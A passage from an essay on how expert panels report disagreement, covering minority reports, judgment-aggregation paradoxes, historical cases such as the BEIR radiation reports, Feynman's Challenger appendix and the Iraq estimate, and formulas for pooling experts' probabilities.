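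This approach lets a panel speak as a body without asking any member to pretend to agree, but it misleads readers who take "the panel concludes" to mean that every member believes the conclusion. The UN's AI panel avoided part of this problem by not claiming full agreement in its first report. The approach also doesn't help when members disagree about whether the deliberation was adequate, and an outvoted member will presumably often think it wasn't.

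The philosopher Haixin Dang argues in *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?* (2019) that collaborators can be justified in asserting a claim together while disagreeing about the reasons for it, as long as that disagreement is itself justified. Having different reasons can even be valuable, because the claim may survive if one of them fails. Bright, Dang and Heesen go further in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers* (2017), arguing that not every author has to endorse every sentence of a joint paper. In large physics collaborations, for instance, most authors cannot assess the parts that rely on a few colleagues' expertise. When a group at the US laboratory Fermilab reported possible signs of unknown particles in 2008, nearly a third of its roughly 600 scientists refused to sign the paper. Readers could tell from the missing names that many members were unhappy,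 but they could not tell what the objections were.

Dang (2023) argues in *Minority Reports* that a group without a consensus should publish a majority and a minority report together. Dang's model is the US Supreme Court, where Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg found that a strong dissent made the author of the majority opinion refine and clarify it. If this carries over to science, the threat of a published dissent may force a majority to answer objections without giving the dissenters a veto.

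One test is the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories studied whether facial expressions affect people's emotions. The organisers recruited believers, critics and undecided researchers, and told them in advance that anyone with a substantial disagreement could publish it alongside the main results. Nobody did, because the group dealt with the disagreements in the main text. The organisers also reported that the arrangement made members more confident about taking part. This is encouraging, but a psychology experiment puts much less pressure on its authors than a report that governments will base laws on.

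### A text that governments can use

Governments prefer agreed findings partly because such findings are more stable. Velasco and colleagues warn that AI policy made without scientific consensus is liable to be "torn down and rebuilt". In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) calls for the leading AI research conference to organise the search for agreement, arguing that the field has ways of producing evidence, and a few of synthesising it, but no proper way of forming a consensus. Bommasani seeks agreement only on specific points that would help governments choose feasible measures supported by research. This is a good argument for seeking agreement, but not for withholding findings on which a panel disagrees.

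A better argument for unanimity is that a usable text should at least be consistent, and a panel that votes on each sentence may contradict itself even if none of its members does. Suppose three engineers vote on three statements about a dam.

| | Seepage is weakening the foundations | If seepage is weakening the foundations, the dam is unsafe | The dam is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
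| Engineer B | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer's views are consistent. B thinks the dam can withstand the seepage, and C thinks there is no serious seepage and no other defect. But the majority's report would state that seepage is weakening the foundations, that such seepage would make the dam unsafe, and that the dam is safe.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Panels would like a procedure that works for any combination of consistent views, gives every member equal weight, judges every sentence by the same standard using only the votes on that sentence, and always produces a complete and consistent set of answers. No procedure can do all of this when the sentences are logically connected like the ones in the table. *The theory of judgment aggregation*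 (List, 2009) describes two ways to avoid this problem. A panel can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, in which case it will call the dam unsafe, or it can vote only on the conclusion, in which case it will call the dam safe without giving a collective reason.

Requiring a larger majority can prevent a contradiction, but it may leave the panel unable to draw the obvious conclusion. An 11-member panel with a threshold of eight votes cannot adopt these three statements together. No consistent member accepts both premises and denies that the dam is unsafe, so each member votes for at most two of the three statements. That makes at most 22 votes, and adopting all three would take 24. But eight members could accept one premise and eight the other, with only five accepting both. The report could then contain both premises and nothing about whether the dam is unsafe.

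Bright and colleagues, drawing on a proof by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, point out that unanimity is the only rule of this kind that always avoids such gaps. If every member accepts both premises, every consistent member also accepts the conclusion. But under unanimity the engineers would have nothing to publish, because none of the three statements in the table has unanimous support. Bright and colleagues prefer majority voting on each sentence, but only after discussion and only if the result is consistent.

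Printing the table may be more useful for an assessment panel. Readers could see that the two engineers who consider the dam safe do so for different reasons, and that a majority rejects each reason. This is worth knowing before deciding to leave the dam alone, and neither a vote nor a unanimous text would reveal it. The official also doesn't have to wait for the engineers to agree before acting, as the earlier example of the divided panel showed.

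### Dissent and manufactured doubt

The argument against publishing dissent rests on a well-documented history. In a 1969 memo, someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson called doubt "our product". Oreskes and Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* how industries and their allies used a small number of scientists to make settled questions look open, first on tobacco and later on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. On climate, they trace the controversy to political actors outside the scientific community. There is evidence that the tactic can work. Dang cites research by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014), who found that even modest scientific dissent reduced public support for environmental policy.

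Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann (2013) accept that interested parties misuse dissent but think that suppressing it is the wrong remedy. In Miller's summary, they argue that requiring scientists to present a united front before anyone acts gives the public a false picture of science, may silence dissenters who have a point, and sets a standard that science will often fail to meet. If governments may act only when experts are unanimous, an industry that wants to prevent action needs to find only one expert who disagrees.

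*Consilience, convergence, and consensus* reports a similar observation by the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson, that opponents in a public debate can discredit an appeal to consensus just by finding some scientists who disagree. A panel that has already published an 8–3 split, and the reasons for it, is harder to discredit when a dissenter appears on television.

A way to tell harmful dissent from useful dissent would help. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) propose four conditions that are together sufficient for dissent to be harmful: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research violates established standards, it protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the producers and the public are largely different people. Research rigged by a tobacco company would meet all four. The dissent of an engineer who has studied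 a dam's drawings and thinks it has a 1% chance of failing would not, because she has broken no professional standard. But a majority that wants to get rid of an awkward colleague should not be the only judge of whether the conditions are met.

Dang concedes that special interests may capture minority reports and recommends that authors sign them, so readers can see who is dissenting. Signatures do not help much if whoever appoints the panel has already filled it with sympathisers.

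### The Energy Department's climate report

In the spring of 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers to write a report on climate science. The five, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, were well-known critics of the mainstream view. His department published their work in July as *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. They concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive cuts in emissions might do more harm than good. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency cited the report in a proposal to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare.

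More than 85 scientists, coordinated by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages within about five weeks. They went through the report chapter by chapter and accused its authors of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting it. In September, a National Academies committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger. Two advocacy groups had meanwhile sued under a law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced and to work in the open. Wright dissolved the group that wrote the report, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken that law. The agency completed the repeal in February, relying on its reading of the Clean Air Act instead of the report.

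The five authors' agreement was very weak evidence, because Wright had chosen people whose views he could have predicted. The number of critics does not settle the matter either, since they were volunteers who had come together to criticise the report. Their detailed reply is better evidence than their number, because readers can compare each disputed passage with the research it cites.

The episode confirms that a government can use scientific dissent for political purposes. But a unanimity rule at the IPCC or the Academies could not have prevented it, because the five had a government department to publish their report and didn't need space in anyone else's. If the IPCC had printed their objections in its own reports, the department could have quoted them under the IPCC's name, which is a real drawback. But the IPCC's answers would have appeared on the same page, and the critics would not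 have had to write their responses in five weeks.

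## Minority statements and other records of dissent

A panel that decides to publish its members' objections must also decide where to print them and who writes them. If the majority summarises an objection in a sentence, readers may learn that somebody disagreed but not why, and the dissenter may not recognise the argument.

### Where dissent appears and who words it

A minority statement is a text, published in or with a report, in which one or more members say where and why they disagree with the report. Dissenters have also used other forms, some of which give them more control over the wording and some less.

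| Form | Where readers find it | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote or boxed note | Close to the disputed sentence | The dissenter, in very little space |
| Signed statement | In the report, usually near the end | The dissenter, within any limit on length |
| Paired appendices | At the back of the report, one for each side | Each side controls its own |
| Separate report | Outside the official report | The dissenters alone |
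| Recorded vote | In the report or the minutes | Nobody, unless members also give reasons |
| Resignation | In the press, or nowhere | The departing member, then journalists |

Dissenters usually have to choose between visibility and space. A footnote is visible to anyone who reads the disputed sentence, but it has room for only a line or two of argument. Members who publish separately can write as much as they like, though many readers of the official report will never see it. Some panels limit even signed statements. A US commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, allowed one page per dissent in its *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)*, even when several members dissented together. A page is enough to say that a recommendation would cost too much, but not to critique a statistical model in detail.

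A published vote shows how large the minority was but not why it disagreed. The US Food and Drug Administration partly solves this by having advisory committee members vote simultaneously and then explain their votes aloud for the record. Resignation leaves the least record of dissent. The economist Richard Tol withdrew from the team drafting the summary of the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts because he found the draft alarmist. The summary did not mention this, so its readers would have had to learn it from a newspaper.

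### The rules at EFSA and the National Academies

The EU's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), which founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), requires the agency's panels to decide by a majority of their members and to record minority opinions. Under EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2020), a panel has 15 to 25 members, two-thirds of whom must attend, and everyone present votes for or against the draft. Because an opinion needs a majority of the whole membership, a panel of 21 needs 11 votes even if only 14 members attend.

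A dissenter at EFSA must explain the minority opinion to the panel no later than the meeting at which the panel votes on the draft. The opinion must name its author, identify the disputed passage and give supporting arguments, and the panel must discuss it. EFSA then publishes the minority opinion inside the official one and puts the panel's comments on it in the minutes. The majority therefore hears the objection in time to change the text, and readers know which passage the dissenter rejects. The European Commission (2008) similarly requires its own scientific committees to publish minority opinions with their authors' names.

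What individual EFSA members say in deliberation is confidential unless they put it in a signed minority statement. A member with a mild doubt therefore has to either write a signed argument against colleagues or leave the doubt off the public record, and will probably often leave it off.

The National Academies have published much less about how a member should dissent. According to a description of the study process that they had online in December 2016, each committee member "has the right to issue a dissenting opinion". Their current review guidelines do not mention dissent but require all authors to approve the revised draft before release. Presumably a dissenter can approve a report that contains the dissent, but the guidelines do not cover a member who refuses to approve. Under their *Principles and practices that guide our work*, drafts and review documents remain confidential after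 publication, so an outsider cannot find out, as one often can at the IPCC, whether somebody raised an objection and later dropped it.

Members seldom use these rights. The NIH's consensus panels allowed minority reports, but Dang notes that they produced only three, compared with more than 160 consensus reports. The head of the unit that supports EFSA's panel on health claims told a conference in 2011 that the panel had never had a minority opinion, although other EFSA panels had published some. According to NutraIngredients' *Health claims chief* (2011), the official was answering the food company Danone, which wanted the panel to make dissenting views public. Danone's request was not neutral, because the company had a commercial interest in health claims. But complete agreement on dozens of contested claims would also be expected if panel members with doubts found it easier to give way.

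### Three radiation panels

Radiation committees have considered for decades how much harm a small dose does. Three of them dealt with their dissenters in quite different ways.

The geneticists on the National Academy of Sciences' 1956 panel mostly kept their disagreements private because they feared looking divided. The 16-member panel, led by the mathematician Warren Weaver, had to recommend a limit on the American public's exposure to man-made radiation. It chose an average of 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) to the reproductive cells by the age of 30.

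*Of Epistemes and Insects* quotes a later account of the main dispute by James Crow, a member of the panel. Hermann Muller wanted to estimate the damage by a "genetic load" argument. Natural selection eventually removes each harmful mutation from the population through somebody's early death or failure to have children, so one can measure the total harm by counting mutations. Many colleagues thought it misleading to equate human welfare with Darwinian fitness. The panel compromised by using Muller's argument alongside other ways of describing the damage.

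Some of this appeared in the published text. The panel conceded that some geneticists did not find the count of mutations very meaningful, but it named none of them and assured readers that all geneticists reached the same basic conclusions. Six members had estimated how many mutant genes the next generation would inherit if everyone in the United States received 10 roentgens. Four arrived at about 5 million, and the other two were within a factor of two of that figure. The six thought the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Readers could not tell what the other ten members thought of the exercise.

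The experts' show of agreement, which John Beatty describes in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), worked at the time. The Academy sent the report to public libraries across the country, and over the following decade the congressional committee on atomic energy moved slowly towards endorsing the linear, no-threshold model, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996). Under that model, any dose of radiation does some harm, in proportion to its size.

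Because the National Academy of Sciences' BEAR I Genetics Panel published no signed dissents with its 1956 report, people still argue about what its members believed. In *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I Genetics Panel Report to the Public* (2022), Edward Calabrese and James Giordano cite letters from four members as evidence that the panel never approved the public version, and they want the Academy to retract it. Calabrese also points out that nine geneticists had submitted estimates, not six. He has a scientific stake in the outcome because he supports hormesis, the idea that low doses can be beneficial. Jan Beyea replies in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science* that the panel suppressed no calculations and that the evidence of the time overwhelmingly favoured a linear model for genetic damage.

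Later evidence partly supports the members who distrusted the count. The panel thought that 30 to 80 roentgens would probably double the natural mutation rate. Later assessments settled on a dose equivalent to about 100 roentgens, above that range but within the panel's wider range of 5 to 150. Studies of about 77,000 children of atomic bomb survivors have found no clear increase in inherited disease.

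The Academies' 1980 report on radiation, known as BEIR III, dealt mainly with cancer, and its authors could not have hidden their differences if they had tried. They had data on people who had received high doses, chiefly the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and had to extrapolate to doses too small for any study to measure the effect directly. The chair, the epidemiologist Edward Radford, favoured a straight line, on which half the dose causes half the cancers. The physicist Harald Rossi favoured a pure quadratic curve, on which half the dose causes a quarter of the cancers. Many of the others preferred to add the two:

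excess cancers = *aD* + *bD*²,

where *D* is the dose and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

Suppose everyone agrees that a high dose, given to a large population, would cause 10,000 extra cancers. At a hundredth of that dose, Radford's line gives 100 cancers and Rossi's curve gives one. The linear-quadratic formula gives about 50 if its two terms contribute equally at the high dose. Regulators of nuclear plants and X-rays deal almost entirely with low doses, where the choice of curve matters far more than the data the members agreed on.

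Radford presented the committee's findings at a press conference in 1979, and Rossi answered with a minority report with much lower estimates. The rewritten report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), included all three models. Radford and Rossi still could not endorse it, for opposite reasons, and the committee printed a dissent from each. Both dissents were also described in the letter sending the report to Douglas Costle, the head of its main customer, the Environmental Protection Agency.

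Both men gave reasons that other scientists could check, and later work undermined Rossi's. He had argued that neutrons, which do more damage than gamma rays, caused many of the cancers at Hiroshima, so the data overstated the danger of ordinary radiation. When physicists recalculated the doses in 1986, they found far too few neutrons at Hiroshima to support his argument. In 1990, BEIR V, a later report in the series, raised the estimated risk about threefold for solid tumours and fourfold for leukaemia.

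This vindicated Radford's view that the 1980 estimates were too low, but not entirely his straight line. The National Academies' *Health Effects of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiations* (1998) reported exploratory calculations in which the Hiroshima data were consistent with halving the linear estimate at low doses, about what the linear-quadratic formula gives in the example. The 1980 report therefore had the shape of the curve roughly right but its height wrong, even though having a dissent on each side can make a report look safe.

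Dissent within Britain's Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) ended up outside its official report. Ministers set up the committee in 2001 to examine whether radioactive substances that people swallow or inhale are more dangerous than the standard models imply. They deliberately appointed people who disagreed, including members from the nuclear industry and official radiation protection, as well as the anti-nuclear campaigners Chris Busby and Richard Bramhall. The majority concluded in 2004 that estimates for some substances could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Busby and Bramhall thought the standard models understated some risks by a factor of hundreds.

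The two campaigners, Busby and Bramhall, wanted a dissenting statement in the report. The committee left it out after government lawyers warned that members might be personally liable for negligent or defamatory claims in it. The two then published a minority report themselves and complained of censorship. Newspapers that would probably have ignored an appendix covered the complaint, so the omission did not prevent publicity. Leaving the statement out also meant that readers of the minority report had no reply from the majority beside each claim.

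An answer would have been useful because the main claim was testable. Around 1950, a Soviet plutonium plant dumped waste into the Techa river, and villagers downstream took in strontium-90, one of the substances Busby considered especially dangerous. Researchers who followed the villagers for decades found cancer risks per unit of dose broadly similar to those of the atomic bomb survivors. These findings are hard to reconcile with an error of several hundredfold and fit better with the majority's more modest estimate of the uncertainty.

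### Paired appendices on how cautious to be

Rossi and Busby made claims about the effects of radiation, so evidence could eventually count against them. It is harder to see what could prove either side right in the dispute in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), an Academies report on how the Environmental Protection Agency assesses toxic air pollutants.

The agency fills gaps in knowledge with default assumptions, such as the assumption that a chemical that causes cancer in rats can also cause it in people. The committee agreed that the agency needed defaults but disagreed about when it should abandon one, and it printed two appendices on the question. In one, Adam Finkel defended "plausible conservatism", meaning the agency should choose believable assumptions that err on the side of protecting health and demand strong evidence before giving them up. In the other, Roger McClellan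 and Warner North wanted the agency to use all the available science and treat defaults as stopgaps. They worried that building caution into the science would hide a policy choice from the officials who ought to make it.

Paired appendices suit a dispute like this one. Each side presented its case at length, and the committee as a whole endorsed neither. Readers could check some of the supporting facts, such as how well animal tests had predicted human cancers for particular chemicals, but how much to spend on avoiding a harm that may not exist is a question of values.

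The views in both appendices later gained some support. The agency moved towards McClellan and North's position in its 2005 guidelines on carcinogens, under which assessors were to start with the available data and use a default only where the data ran out. Another Academies committee, with Finkel as a member, moved part of the way back in 2009 when it recommended keeping a default unless the evidence for an alternative was clearly superior. The 1994 appendices had at least given both groups a clear statement of the choice.

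### Challenger and Iraq

The physicist Richard Feynman agreed with the rest of the presidential commission that the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 because a rubber seal had failed in the cold. But he thought NASA's managers had fooled themselves about risk on a much larger scale, and he wanted to say so more bluntly than the commission did. By his own account, he had to threaten to take his name off the report before the commission agreed to print his "Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle" as Appendix F. He then presented it at his own press conference.

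Feynman's main evidence was that NASA's managers and working engineers disagreed about the chance of losing a shuttle. Managers put it at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also cited a safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

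Shuttles flew another 110 missions after Challenger, and NASA lost Columbia in 2003. At the engineers' figure, the chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is

1 − 0.99^110 ≈ 67%.

At the managers' figure, the chance of such an accident is about 0.1%. One accident can't establish the exact risk, and NASA had made the shuttle safer in the meantime, but the managers' figure was clearly wrong. The appendix became better known than the rest of the report. Most panels don't have a Nobel laureate who is willing to hold a press conference, so its fame is weak evidence of how many people would read a typical dissenting appendix.

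The US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, which Congress received in October 2002, placed a dissent more prominently, but it had less effect. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the State Department's small intelligence service, did not find the evidence compelling, and the estimate included its view in the key judgements at the front.

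Part of the argument was about high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The bureau accepted the view of Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to this, and thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets. It pointed to the very large number of tubes, the way Iraq had tested them and the lack of secrecy in the purchases. Only people with access to the classified evidence could check these reasons. A shorter public version mentioned only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons.

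The bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". That comment was in an annex, about 60 pages away from the passage it disputed. President George W. Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. After the claim was discredited that summer, a senior official said that the president and his national security adviser had not read the footnotes. Few members of Congress seem to have read the full estimate either. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, did read it, and later named the dissents among his reasons for voting against the war.

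After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The bureau's dissent was right, but it had agreed with the other agencies on chemical and biological weapons and was as wrong as they were. A reader who had treated the bureau as the document's one reliable source would have been misled about those weapons, so it was better to judge each dissent by the reasons given for it.

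### Experiments on dissent in groups

Famous cases cannot show how often dissenters are right. People remember Feynman's appendix partly because another shuttle was later lost, and few write about a cautious appendix that turned out to be mistaken. In an experiment, researchers can choose a problem with a known answer and decide which groups get a dissenter.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied how a minority affects other people's thinking, even when it does not persuade them. In an experiment she and Julianne Kwan published in 1987, groups of four people looked at strings of letters and named the first three-letter word they noticed. Nearly everyone read from left to right. The researchers then told some participants that the other three had all found a word by reading backwards, and told other participants that only one had. Next, everyone had to make as many words as possible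 from new strings. People who thought the majority read backwards mostly copied that method. Those told about one backwards reader tried reading forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

The lone reader in this experiment had no better answer than anyone else, but helped by making the others look again. Nemeth and colleagues later compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people assigned to argue it as devil's advocates. Sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking, while devil's advocates tended to make listeners think of more arguments for what they already believed. This finding supports Beatty and Moore's advice that a panel should include people who actually hold the opposing view.

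Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether dissent leads to better decisions. They asked 135 three-person groups to choose between four job candidates, and arranged the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. In a simplified version, candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has four. All three members know all of B's strengths, but each knows a different two of A's. Every member therefore starts out preferring B by four strengths to two, and the group will discover that A is better only if the members share what they alone know.

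Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites succeeded significantly more often, even when none of those favourites was right, and more often still when one member preferred the best candidate from the start. The groups with dissent discussed the candidates more intensively and shared more of the information that only one member had, which explained much of the improvement.

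In a 2012 review of 65 laboratory studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod found that groups whose information was split among members were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Expert panels resemble these groups in an important way because each member knows things that the others do not. An engineer who has inspected a dam's drains is much like a participant who alone knows two of candidate A's strengths. In other respects the comparison is weak. The participants had no careers or reputations to protect, and somebody could solve their problem within an hour. Radford and Rossi had known each other's arguments for years, and they could not have learned what the 1986 dose calculations would show by sharing what they knew in 1980.

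In these experiments, members disagreed before the group decided. The results support appointing people who start with different views and asking each for a judgement before discussion begins. They are only indirect evidence for printing a minority statement, which members usually write after the argument is over. Knowing that their dissent could be published may encourage doubters to speak up earlier, but these experiments did not test that.

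Coates (2024), in *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, used a computer model of a scientific community to study how publishing dissent affects a wider field. Hiding dissent usually left the simulated scientists knowing less, even when one of them was deliberately producing biased results. But when the community reached the correct consensus, it did so faster if dissent was hidden. That speed would matter to a panel with a deadline, although no panel knows in advance that its consensus is correct.

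## How the search for agreement can cut off extreme outcomes

Panel members seldom write minority statements, so most readers learn what a panel thinks only from the text that all its members could accept. If the members disagree about how bad an outcome could get, that text may leave out the worst cases without anyone meaning to hide them. Most of the ways this can happen can also work in reverse and make a report too alarming.

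### Where the ranges overlap

Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson gave a hypothetical example in *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a 2019 Scientific American article about their book on scientific assessments, *Discerning Experts*. Most scientists on a panel think the answer to some question lies between 1 and 10, but some think it could be as high as 100. The whole panel agrees only that values from 1 to 10 are possible, so it reports that range as its consensus.

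Readers will take "1 to 10" to mean that the answer is not 50, but the members who think it could be 100 never agreed to that. A strictly applied unanimity rule would have blocked the sentence "the answer lies between 1 and 10". The overlap argument therefore works only if members let a weak agreement (these values are possible) be treated as a strong one (no others are). They may do so because they are short of time, or because they fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing, a fear that Scientific American reports many scientists share.

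Reporting only the range that all members accept leaves out whichever end they disagree about. If most members thought the answer lay between 10 and 100 and a few thought it could be as low as 1, the panel would report 10 to 100. If the few were right, the report would overstate the danger. For many hazards, though, members disagree about the top of the range, because the harm cannot fall below zero and has no obvious upper limit.

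The range of values that every member accepts gets narrower as a panel grows. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting that the answer could be 100. The chance that all twenty members of a panel accept it is 0.9^20, about 12%. Most panels of twenty would therefore leave out the high value, even if nearly everyone in the field took it seriously.

### Agreeing on what to rule out

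The chair of the same panel could ask which values everyone is willing to exclude. Nobody wants to exclude 1 to 10, and some members refuse to exclude anything up to 100, so the panel reports 1 to 100. Each member has a veto whichever way the chair puts the question. When members must agree on what to include, a veto removes a value from the range, and when they must agree on what to rule out, a veto keeps it in. If *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the ranges that the *n* members consider possible, the panel reports

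*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ (the overlap) if members must agree on what to include, and

*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ (the union) if they must agree on what to rule out.

Some philosophers would regard the union as the truer consensus. *Radical pooling and imprecise probabilities* builds on Isaac Levi's idea that people who disagree can find common ground by suspending judgement about the disputed possibilities. On this panel, that would mean treating 100 as possible until somebody changes the minds of the members who think it is.

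The union of the members' ranges can easily overstate the danger, because a single member can widen it. If each of twenty members independently has a 10% chance of thinking that the answer could be 1,000, there is an 88% chance that at least one does, and the range must then extend to 1,000. A town council can't use a range of 1 to 1,000 to decide how high to build a flood wall. An industry with one friend on the panel could also lower the bottom of the range to zero and then point out that the experts had not ruled out zero harm.

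### Ten experts and one catastrophe

Many panels want to give a single probability rather than a range. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of some catastrophe. Five say 0.1%, three say 2% and two say 30%. All ten accept that the chance is between 0.1% and 30%, so a panel that published only what everyone accepts could truthfully write either "at least 0.1%" or "at most 30%".

The panel could instead use pooling, which means combining the ten probabilities into one by a formula. The best-known formula is the arithmetic mean, the sum of the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ divided by their number:

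If five experts put the probability of an extreme outcome at 0.1%, three put it at 2% and two put it at 30%, the mean of their estimates is (5 × 0.1% + 3 × 2% + 2 × 30%) / 10 = 6.65%.

The median of the ten answers is 1.05%, halfway between the fifth-lowest, 0.1%, and the sixth-lowest, 2%.

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. One turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root:

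*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The pooled probability is then *O* / (1 + *O*). The experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0204 and 0.4286, so

*O* = (0.001⁵ × 0.0204³ × 0.4286²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0083,

which is a probability of about 0.8%.

The highest of these results is more than sixty times the minimum that everyone accepts, although no expert has changed an estimate. The table also shows what happens to the results if the two most worried experts leave the panel, or if one of the five least worried lowers their estimate to one in a billion.

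| Method | All ten experts | Without the two at 30% | One expert says one in a billion instead of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum that all accept | 0.1% | 0.1% | One in a billion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Median | 1.05% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.65% | 0.8% | 6.64% |

### Choosing a formula

The arithmetic mean suits an official who must act now and doesn't know which expert to trust, like the one with the divided dam panel's report. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that if exactly one expert is right and nobody can tell which, the average of their probabilities is the correct figure to use. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 billion euros and a precaution costing 2 billion would prevent it. The precaution is worth buying if the probability is 6.65%, which makes the expected loss 6.65 billion, but not if it is 0.8%, which makes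 the expected loss about 0.8 billion.

The arithmetic mean also gives consistent answers to related questions. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean gives every event one third. The geometric mean of odds gives every event about 32.5%, for a total of only about 97%. Scaling the figures up to 100% makes an event's probability depend on whether anybody also asked about the others. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, note that with the arithmetic mean, adding hail to the agenda cannot change the panel's probability of snow.

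The main objection to averaging is that a few high answers can dominate. The two experts at 30% contribute 6 of the 6.65 percentage points. In a counter-example from the discussion below the essay, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make lottery tickets a bargain. In a reply, similar answers are given to a different question, the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess that the chance is tiny because the sequence is long, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two outliers alike, even though it would be foolish to believe the first or dismiss the second.

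The theoretical case for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the experts take account of new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the ten experts learn of a test result that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten. If they update first and then take the arithmetic mean, they get about 22%. If they take the mean first and then update it, they get about 42%. The geometric mean of odds is about 7.7% either way. Dietrich and List warn that, with the arithmetic mean, somebody who controls when the evidence comes out can influence the panel's answer.

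Participants in the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds* also cite results from the forecasting site Metaculus, where medians and averages of log odds (another name for the geometric mean of odds) have done better than averages of probabilities on yes-or-no questions. This is a good reason to prefer those methods for ordinary forecasts, but a weaker one for catastrophes, since nobody can score the same experts on hundreds of catastrophes.

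The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to confident low answers. If one expert on a panel of ten answers zero, the result is zero whatever the other nine answer. When every estimate is below 50%, this method never gives a higher figure than the arithmetic mean, so using it for unlikely disasters usually makes them look less likely. The reverse holds when every estimate is above 50%, and one overconfident expert at 99.9999% could lead the panel to overestimate the risk.

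The median is the safest choice if some members may be careless or have an interest in the answer. But it doesn't depend on how far away the outliers are. The two most worried experts could raise their estimates from 30% to 99% and the median would stay at 1.05%. Similarly, if six of the ten experts were wrongly alarmed, the other four could lower their estimates without changing the median.

All three formulas give a result between the lowest and highest answers, which may be wrong if the experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts start at 10%, each finds separate evidence of danger, and each moves to 25%. Each piece of evidence triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Tripling them twice gives 1:1, so together the experts should say 50%. Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling. They recommend it when experts have private information, and geometric pooling when experts share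 all their information and differ only in how they interpret it.

Most panels are somewhere in between, and multiplicative pooling can go badly wrong for them. It requires a shared starting point, with odds *O*₀, before anyone saw their private evidence:

*O* = *O*₀ × (*o*₁ / *O*₀) × (*o*₂ / *O*₀) × … × (*o*ₙ / *O*₀).

If the ten experts all started at 1%, the formula gives about 0.14%. If they all started at 0.5%, it gives about 43%. An expert who now says 0.1% has cut the odds about tenfold from 1% but only about fivefold from 0.5%, and these differences multiply across ten experts. Few experts could state their starting probability that precisely. And if several of them are relying on the same frightening study, the formula counts it several times and overstates the danger.

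### Earlier figures and missing ones

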